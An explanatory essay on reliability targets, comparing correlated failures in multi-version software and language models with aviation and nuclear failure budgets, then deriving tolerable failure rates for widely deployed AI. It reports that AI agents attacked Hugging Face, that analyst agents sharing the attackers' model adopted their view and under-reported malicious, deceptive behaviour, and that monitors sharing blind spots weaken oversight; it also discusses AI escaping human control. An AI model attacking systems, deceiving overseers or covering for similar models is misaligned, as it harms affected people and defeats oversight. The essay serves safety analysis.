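Software engineers have long hoped to reduce shared failures through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run on the same input, and the majority decides the output. Butler and Finelli (1991) show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that if three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. They accept independence as a reasonable assumption for the physical breakdown of computers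 with separate housings and power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and people working separately can make the same reasoning mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program analyzed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same one million new cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had undergone several million tests.

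The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would have been expected if their failures had been independent. At least three failed together on 704 cases, when the expected number for the whole experiment was less than one. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Programs from different universities shared failures too. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those cases, although it failed on fewer than 0.1% of cases overall. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake, including all 37 times that another program did.

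Majority voting among three programs would still have cut the failure rate about 19-fold, but a designer who assumed independent failures would have expected a cut of more than 600-fold. The average single program failed 702 times in a million cases. Based on the joint failures, at least two of three programs chosen at random from the 27 would have failed together about 37 times in a million. The beta-factor model gives roughly this result with a β of 5%.

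Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misrepresenting it. According to Butler and Finelli, other experiments had confirmed by 1991 that separately written programs do not fail independently.

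Cost used to be another obstacle, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may share its mistakes.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

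Using models from different companies would avoid identical weights, but the models may still have learned from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers models gave to multiple-choice questions. They used published results for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard.

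When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible explanation is that better models no longer make their own individual mistakes and fail only on questions that nearly all models get wrong. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing may have removed the unique faults from their programs and left the common ones.

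Some of the agreement comes from the questions, because some have wrong answers that any model is prone to give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against interpreting raw agreement without allowing for this. It also uses a stricter measure, which takes the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models answering GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the result ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, so the choice of models can greatly affect how many errors they share.

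Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when companies use different models to screen job applicants. In their simulation, each company interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 companies had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

Shared errors also weaken any safeguard in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a grader, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

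All of these measurements cover ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count. They don't show how often two models would miss the same catastrophic action. A monitor that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes but has the same blind spot as the model it watches gives less protection than its score suggests.

METR faced this difficulty when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analyst agents often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the analyst agents lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had lied.

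## What failure rates do aviation and nuclear engineering require?

Because aircraft and reactor designers can't rule out every failure, they work to a *failure budget*, the highest failure rate a system may have given the harm a failure would do. For an airliner, each kind of catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. For American nuclear plants, the goal is less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The two figures can't be compared directly because they use different units and cover different events.

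### Severity classes for aircraft failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of American airliners. Its regulations use terms such as "extremely improbable" to limit failures, and its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives numbers for those terms. The limits apply to *failure conditions*, which are states that affect the aircraft or the people on it, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, regardless of which combination of faults and mistakes caused them.

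| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of one type | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, death or serious injury for a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of one type | 10^-7 |
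| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of one type | 10^-9 |

These limits are approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise. The FAA can accept a calculated rate of 3 × 10^-9 as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a calculated rate below the limit does not guarantee approval. The FAA wants calculations to support engineering judgment, not replace it, so a calculation alone won't satisfy the agency if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can occur.

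### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's history of the subject, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, and so set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all systems together. But adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

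10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. All three inputs were imprecise, and the regulators chose the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft for convenience. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions would need a limit of 10^-10 for each to stay within the same total.

The limit also permits more accidents than the phrase "extremely improbable" might suggest. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. A single failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per flight hour has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, but if 100 failure conditions are all at that limit, the expected number of accidents is 7.5. The FAA does not regard its figures as predictions of the accident rate. It has kept them because airliners designed using these figures and other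 design rules remain acceptably safe in service.

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to extend the figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Building the figure from less reliable parts

No manufacturer could make every pump and valve so reliable that it fails only once in a billion hours, but redundancy makes this unnecessary. Suppose an aircraft has two independent hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and it can land safely with either one. On a 2.5-hour flight, each has a 2.5 × 10^-5 chance of failing. The chance that both fail is the square of that, 6.25 × 10^-10 per flight, or 2.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour. This is a quarter of the limit, although each system alone fails at 10,000 times the limit.

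This works only if the crew or the mechanics notice the first failure. Engineers use the term *latent failure* for one that nobody notices when it happens. If one hydraulic system can fail without warning, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed reaches about 1% just before each check. The other system still fails once in 100,000 hours, so the aircraft could then lose both at a rate of 10^-7 per flight hour, 100 times the limit.

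For a real aircraft, engineers use a *fault tree*. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together, then add the results for the different combinations.

The FAA gives an example with seven combinations of failures, six with two failures and one with three. In the most likely combination, one component fails during the flight, with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7, while another has already failed unnoticed, with a probability of 4 × 10^-3. The probability of both is 10^-9 per flight. The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight. Since the flight lasts 2.5 hours, that is 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which meets the limit of one in a billion.

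The example still breaks two other rules, which apply when a latent failure and one further failure are enough to cause a catastrophe. The probability of the latent failure must not exceed one in 1,000, but in the most likely combination of failures it is four times that. Once the latent failure has happened, the remaining failures must have a combined rate of no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour, but one component fails at twice that rate. A designer therefore can't make up for a part that is often broken without anyone noticing by pairing it with an extremely reliable one, even if the product of the two probabilities is tiny.

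The regulations also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A bracket whose failure would bring down the aircraft needs a backup even if it fails only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception when any experienced person would agree that a failure would not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use a probability to make that case.

For this purpose, the FAA accounts for common-cause failures by counting a set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If 1% of the failures in the hydraulic example had a cause that disabled both systems, the aircraft would lose both at least 10^-7 times per hour, 100 times the limit. Manufacturers therefore check each zone of the aircraft for hazards that could reach several systems, such as a fire or leaking fluid. They also look for sensors that feed several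 systems and mistakes in design and maintenance that could affect every backup.

### How a wrong assumption defeats the calculation

A correct calculation gives no protection if the manufacturer has put the failure in the wrong severity class. A fault that occurs once in a million flight hours is ten times rarer than it needs to be if its effect is major, but 1,000 times too frequent if its effect is catastrophic. Classifying a catastrophic failure as major also removes the ban on single failures, which applies only to catastrophic conditions, and the manufacturer may analyze the fault less thoroughly.

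The class often depends on what the pilots do. A fault that would destroy the aircraft if they ignored it may be only major if they recognize it and respond in time. The FAA lets manufacturers take credit for such a response as long as it doesn't require exceptional skill or strength. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so the classification can depend on an unquantified judgment about people. It asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all. Its 2024 revision also implements a 2020 law in which Congress instructed the agency to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

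Assumptions about flying conditions can matter just as much. The FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, which alerts pilots that the wings are about to lose lift, it lists both one in 100 flights, based on observations in service, and four in a million flights, from a 2017 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Suppose that losing the warning in that condition would be catastrophic, and that the limit is one in a billion flights. The first probability would then allow the warning to fail on one in ten million of the occasions when pilots need it, and the second would allow one in 4,000. The same warning system could therefore pass or fail depending on which figure the manufacturer chose.

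The FAA exempts emergency lighting and escape equipment from the probability limits and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Evacuations happen in so many different circumstances that the agency has found no way to define suitable scenarios for calculating how often this equipment would fail when people needed it.

### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can use the records of many similar hydraulic pumps to estimate how often one will wear out. But there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for programming mistakes, according to Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools to the aerospace industry. These design errors are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger them arise.

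The aviation industry uses a standard called DO-178C to control how developers write software. The standard assigns each program a level based on how much harm a malfunction could do, and programs that could do more harm need a more rigorous development process. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, developers who use the standard should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

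The FAA calls this approach *development assurance* and accepts it for complex systems because nobody can test them exhaustively. There may be too many tests to run or too many possible states to identify. Developers write down everything the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. They must also show that a fault in one part cannot spread through the rest.

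So the one-in-a-billion figure does not include the chance of a programming mistake. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as parts breaking down. An airliner can meet the numerical limit for every failure condition and still crash because its software exactly followed a faulty requirement.

In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) criticized the idea that anyone could show software to be as reliable as these limits require. He wrote that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, required the one-in-a-billion rate for the device running the software, whereas the FAA applies it to failure conditions of the aircraft. His objection holds either way, because a software fault can lead to a failure condition.

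The best developers he knew of still delivered programs with mistakes. Ladkin and three colleagues had agreed that good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. The British company Praxis had achieved 0.04 per 1,000 lines on a smart card system, or about four defects in its 100,000 lines. Many defects cause failures only very rarely. In a study of IBM software from 1975 to 1980, a third of the reports of design errors concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

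Ladkin also wrote that nobody had demonstrated a reliable link between following a development-process model and the quality of the resulting software. He preferred rigorous mathematical methods, which eliminate whole classes of error, but he thought even these could not support claims of extremely low failure rates, and he advised people to stop making such claims.

If he was right, DO-178C gives regulators good reasons to trust a program but no way to quantify that trust. Regulators can still look at how earlier aircraft have performed. For some systems, the FAA accepts service experience as evidence when a new system closely resembles earlier ones, but a new kind of software has no such record.

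### What EASA asks of machine-learned components

Machine learning makes development assurance harder because a component's behavior comes from training data rather than from code that someone wrote line by line. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that such behavior may be hard to describe fully through the usual method, in which engineers break a system's requirements down into requirements for each part. It also said that introducing AI could not lower safety expectations.

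In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which set out a general framework. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply that framework to specific branches of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them under their oversight (level 2). In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance that covers level 3, where there might be no human present during the operation. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to the techniques covered.

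EASA's approach requires a developer to define the *operational domain*, the conditions in which the component will work. The developer must also show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and that the component performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal situations and edge cases as well as normal ones. After approval, the operator must watch for declining performance and for data that no longer resemble the training data.

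In the trade publisher Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described two restrictions on AI systems that are stricter than anything that applies to a typical chatbot. EASA said it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be. It also ruled out learning during operation in certified environments, so a component can change only through a controlled and documented update. Between updates, an airliner's AI remains the system that the developer tested.

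EASA's September account of this framework contains no maximum failure rate for a machine-learned component. EASA instead asks for an appropriate level of performance and for evidence linked to the aircraft's safety assessment, with more evidence where the risk is greater. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining the operational domain, but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them. An earlier research project for EASA looked for practical methods to assess whether data are representative, whether performance carries over to new data, and whether models are robust.

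The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans should remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035.

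### Targets for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators start from the harm to people who live near a plant. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) health objectives, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of dying from cancer or to their existing risk of dying in an accident. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kadak (2008) put the annual risk of dying from cancer at about two in 1,000, which would allow a plant to add at most about two in a million a year.

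Engineers can't easily check a reactor design against a cancer rate, so the NRC (1997) staff proposed two subsidiary objectives for decisions about particular plants. The first is a *core damage frequency* of 10^-4 per reactor-year, meaning that an accident would seriously damage the reactor's fuel once in 10,000 reactor-years. The second concerns *large early release frequency*, which is how often an accident would also release a large amount of radioactive material early, when people nearby may not have had time to leave. Many accidents that damage the core would not cause such a release, because the building around the reactor can hold the material in.

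Both frequencies come from *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which engineers identify the breakdowns and mistakes that could lead to an accident and combine their probabilities, much as they do for an aircraft. The core damage target covers the total frequency from all causes, whereas the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of exactly 10^-4 per year, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average.

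Because the estimates are uncertain, the NRC has to decide which value to compare with the target. According to NRC staff (1999), the safety goals apply to the mean of the probability distribution, which gives a lot of weight to bad possibilities even when they are unlikely. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is 10^-5 and a 10% chance that it is 10^-3. The mean is 1.09 × 10^-4, so the plant misses the target of 10^-4, even though its most likely frequency is a tenth of the target. A plant known with certainty to have a frequency of 9 × 10^-5 would pass.

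A mean does not show how confident the engineers are. In 1997, the staff acknowledged that it had used the safety goals without stating confidence numerically. Two plants with the same mean can therefore look equally safe when compared with the target, even if one estimate is based on decades of data and the other mostly on judgment.

A nuclear plant that misses a target does not automatically break the law. The Commission, which heads the agency, told its staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. It had also decided that the subsidiary objectives were useful for regulatory decisions but did not need to be in the policy statement. The aviation rules are firmer, because an airliner does not comply if its design allows a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

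### Failures per hour and failures per demand

Some safety equipment is idle most of the time. A reactor's emergency pumps, for instance, might not be needed for years, but they must start when they are. Engineers describe such equipment by its probability of failure *on demand*, which is the chance that it fails each time it has to act.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts the safety functions of electronic systems into integrity levels and limits how often each level may fail. The limit is a probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or run continuously. According to Ladkin, the most critical systems may have no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

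The same device can look very different under the two measurements. Suppose an emergency valve fails to close once in every 1,000 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years, or roughly 10^-7 times per hour. If the plant needs it ten times a day, it will fail between three and four times a year.

A safety system with modest reliability per demand can be enough if demands are rare, as with fire protection on aircraft. The FAA puts the probability of a cargo compartment fire at 3.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour. If the system that detects and extinguishes fires failed on one demand in 100, uncontrolled cargo fires would occur at 3.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is below the limit for catastrophic failure conditions. Because these fires are rare, the FAA allows a fire protection system without a backup, as long as any single failure that disables it meets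 the limit for major failure conditions.

A rate per flight hour can also understate risk that is concentrated in one phase of a flight. For a failure that matters only in one phase, the FAA therefore divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing and does so on five flights in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the rate would be 0.5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is within the limit. Under the FAA's method, the rate is 5 × 10^-9 per hour, which exceeds it.

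The nuclear target is closer to the aviation one when both are expressed per hour. A core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year is about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour, since a year has 8,760 hours. That is 11 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, but only about a ninth of the 10^-7 that British regulators allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. Even per hour, the nuclear figure is for damage to reactor cores, which may not kill anyone, while the aviation figures are for accidents that usually destroy an aircraft with people on board.

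| Unit | Example | What a conversion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Per flight hour | 10^-9 for each catastrophic failure condition | The length of a flight and the number of failure conditions |
| Per flight | A fault that matters only during landing | The number of flights; the FAA counts each as one hour |
| Per reactor-year | 10^-4 for core damage from all causes | The number of reactors and the hours each one runs |
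| Per hour of operation | 10^-8 for dangerous failures of the most critical systems under IEC 61508 | The hours of use |
| Per demand | One failure in 1,000 attempts to close the emergency valve | How often the demand arises |

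## What failure rate would widely deployed AI have to meet?

A failure budget for AI can start in the same place as the aviation and nuclear ones, with a decision about how much harm to tolerate. Someone picks a yearly probability of catastrophe and divides it by the number of interactions in a year. Two adjustments then relax the result, because most interactions give a model no chance to cause a catastrophe, and because other barriers may stop a failure before it does serious harm:

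*p* = *T* / (*N* × *s* × *b*)

Here *T* is the tolerable probability of catastrophe per year, *N* is the number of interactions per year, *s* is the share of interactions in which a catastrophe is possible, and *b* is the probability that no other barrier stops the failure. The result, *p*, is the highest acceptable failure rate in interactions where a catastrophe is possible.

Suppose a service handles 10^12 interactions a year, about the pace of ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, and the tolerance is 10^-4 catastrophes a year, or one every 10,000 years on average.

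| Step | Assumption | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the tolerance by exposure | 10^-4 a year, 10^12 interactions | 10^-16 per interaction |
| Count only dangerous interactions | One interaction in a million | 10^-10 per dangerous interaction |
| Allow for other barriers | They stop 99 failures in 100 | 10^-8 per dangerous interaction |

Measuring the failure rate over only the dangerous interactions doesn't make the service any safer. If one in a million interactions is dangerous, a model that fails in 10^-10 of those and never anywhere else fails in 10^-16 of all interactions. Measuring the rate this way helps only if the developer can tell which million interactions a year are dangerous.

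Underestimating the share of interactions that are dangerous can make a model seem much safer than it is. If the share is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, a model that fails in 10^-10 of dangerous interactions has nearly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without other barriers, almost 1,000 times the tolerated risk. The share will probably grow as people let agents run commands and move money.

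### The same budget per hour

The FAA's limits are per flight hour, so comparing AI with aircraft requires converting interactions to hours. If each of the 10^12 interactions takes an agent 36 seconds, they add up to ten billion agent-hours a year, equivalent to about 1.1 million agents working around the clock. The budget is then 10^-14 per agent-hour, 100,000 times stricter than the 10^-9 per flight hour that the FAA allows for one catastrophic failure condition.

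Most of that gap comes from exposure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year covers three million hours, and the agents' total is about 3,300 times as large. The rest comes from the lower risk tolerated for AI. A failure condition at exactly 10^-9 per hour has a 0.3% chance of occurring in that fleet in a year, which is 30 times the 10^-4 chance assumed for AI.

The aviation limit is an average over all flight hours, including the uneventful ones, so the fairer comparison is with the AI budget of 10^-14 per agent-hour. If only one agent-hour in a million is dangerous, that budget becomes 10^-8 per dangerous hour, which looks ten times looser than the aviation limit because it leaves out the safe hours. For a billion agents running continuously, the budget would be about 10^-17 per agent-hour.

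### How much risk is tolerable?

The tolerance of 10^-4 was set for much smaller disasters. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, gives the personal views of a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. Oil and gas engineers sort hazards on a *risk matrix*, a grid of probability against consequence. The highest yearly risk they routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. That is also about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but everyone involved knows the risk and considers the work worth it.

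A failure that would kill everyone should have a stricter probability limit than one that would kill a single person. A 10^-4 chance per year of killing one person amounts to 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways regulators choose a limit on risk. They can copy another industry, weigh costs against benefits, or look at risks that people already take, such as driving. Most seem to copy, but existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 10^-6 a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10^-11, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. The paper offers a framework for choosing a limit for AI but doesn't propose a number.

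Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a maximum risk of one in 100 million a year. In testimony from December 2025, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he applied this figure to extinction from AI, saying the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, he applied it to losing control of AI and said it was in line with nuclear reactor requirements.

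The nuclear comparison is loose. The NRC's goal for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, while *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch's column about Russell's reasoning, puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million. The asteroid comparison makes more sense because a limit based on it would keep AI from adding much to a risk everyone already faces, but it doesn't account for AI's benefits.

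With 10^12 interactions a year and no other barriers, these tolerances imply the following budgets:

| Tolerance | Probability per year | Per interaction | If one interaction in a million is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, in oil and gas (MIRI) | 10^-4 | 10^-16 | 10^-10 |
| 1,000 deaths, most lenient (Koessler and colleagues) | 10^-6 | 10^-18 | 10^-12 |
| Extinction or loss of control (Russell) | 10^-8 | 10^-20 | 10^-14 |
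| 1,000 deaths, strictest (Koessler and colleagues) | 10^-11 | 10^-23 | 10^-17 |

Oddly, the strictest limit for 1,000 deaths is 1,000 times lower than Russell's limit for extinction. A limit taken from another industry reflects that industry's politics and its idea of what to count.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong argue for strict standards more generally. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from other fields to show that most require a very high probability of safety, even when far less than human extinction is at stake. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than any past technology has met, because people will depend on it more than on anything before it, but doesn't say how strict.

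### The Compton constant

Some writers on AI risk look to the Manhattan Project for a precedent. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to MIRI, one of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, instead describes an estimate of less than three in 100,000, which led Compton to support the first test, and calls the story apocryphal. Because the figure differs tenfold between the two accounts, it is a weak basis for a standard.

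Tegmark and his co-authors named a quantity after Compton all the same. The *Compton constant* is the probability that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, escapes human control. It is something to estimate, not a limit to meet. They also considered what happens if the danger recurs. If people must keep such a system under control on repeated occasions, one every interval τ, and each has a probability *p* of permanent failure, the chance that they are still in control after time *t* is

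*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

and the half-life of human control is τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*). With one occasion a day and a *p* of 10^-4, the half-life is 19 years. At three in a million, it is about 630 years. Making the occasions ten times rarer helps as much as making each one ten times safer.

Experts' estimates of the danger are far above any of these tolerances. In an MIT-led survey covered in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, in the next five years. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the tolerance of 10^-4. These estimates cover society as a whole and include deliberate misuse and unemployment, so they can't be turned into a failure rate per interaction.

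MIRI's engineer starts from a 5% to 10% chance of extinction, the median in a 2023 survey of AI experts. In the engineer's very rough estimate, an international ban on superintelligence might cut that risk ten- to a hundredfold, and massive investment in alignment research might cut it another tenfold. A thousandfold cut would still leave a 5% risk at 5 in 100,000, about 17 times the three in a million attributed to Compton. The engineer acknowledges that this compares the total risk from a whole field with yearly risks from single projects, and that it leaves out the benefits of AI.

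### Do laws and company policies state a probability?

Several laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) set numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) is an interview with the computer scientist Stephen Casper, whose group studied AI-enabled terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The group chose those figures because some of these laws use them.

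Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with similar thresholds, according to UA.News' *Anthropic предлагает блокировать модели ИИ при риске гибели более 50 человек*. If independent evaluators found a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a judge to stop the model's release. Nobody can calculate a failure budget from "foreseeable and imminent" because it doesn't specify a probability. Two evaluators who agree that 50 deaths is a catastrophe could still tolerate probabilities that differ by a factor of a million.

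Koessler and colleagues point to a provision of the EU AI Act that requires measures against systemic risk to take account of the risk's severity and probability, but that wording sets no maximum probability. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 address loss of control.

AI companies' policies have relied on *capability thresholds*, which trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues discussed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wrote that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A year and a half later, an engineer at MIRI wrote that they knew of no major lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate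 of its *residual risk*, the risk left after safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, then use it to help decide where to set capability thresholds. They don't want companies to replace those thresholds with a probability yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate. To counter that incentive, a regulator could have different assessors each judge one stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release.

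Companies can also move their own limits. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, says nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then shifted them as competition grew. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should help decide what is safe enough.

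### What should the tolerance be divided by?

A request for a soup recipe can't lead to a pandemic, and most of the trillion interactions are about as harmless, so it seems unreasonable to spread the tolerance over all of them. The share *s* in the formula accounts for this, but someone has to estimate it, and the subject of a request doesn't reliably show whether the interaction should be counted. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working through a benchmark in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated. A developer that counted only conversations about weapons or real targets would have left them out.

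Some dangers may be better measured per decision than per interaction. Koessler and colleagues suggest that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to release a model. If a developer releases ten models a year, a yearly tolerance of 10^-4 allows each release a 10^-5 chance of leading to catastrophe. Measuring risk per release suits a flaw that every copy of a model shares. A limit of 10^-5 per release permits the same yearly risk as 10^-16 per interaction, though it sounds much easier to meet. No developer can test it by releasing 100,000 models and counting how many lead to catastrophe.

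The tolerance may also have to cover more than one company. If ten companies each run a service of this size, and 10^-4 is the limit for all of them together, each company's limit is 10^-17 per interaction. Dividing the tolerance among types of catastrophe also lowers the limit for each. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but one danger could now account for most of it.

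Russell says in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* that governments should set a separate limit for each type of consequence. He acknowledges in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft.

### Human error and lost benefits

For ordinary mistakes, it is right to compare AI with people, who make mistakes far more often than once in 10^16 attempts. Requiring such a low failure rate from AI may therefore seem unfair.

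If doctors made a fatal error in one in 100,000 prescriptions and a model did so in one in 200,000 (both rates are invented), switching to the model would save lives, even though its error rate would far exceed every budget in the table.

Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing one, such as cyberattacks. If AI creates a new risk, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no human rate to compare it with, so the limit has to apply to the whole risk.

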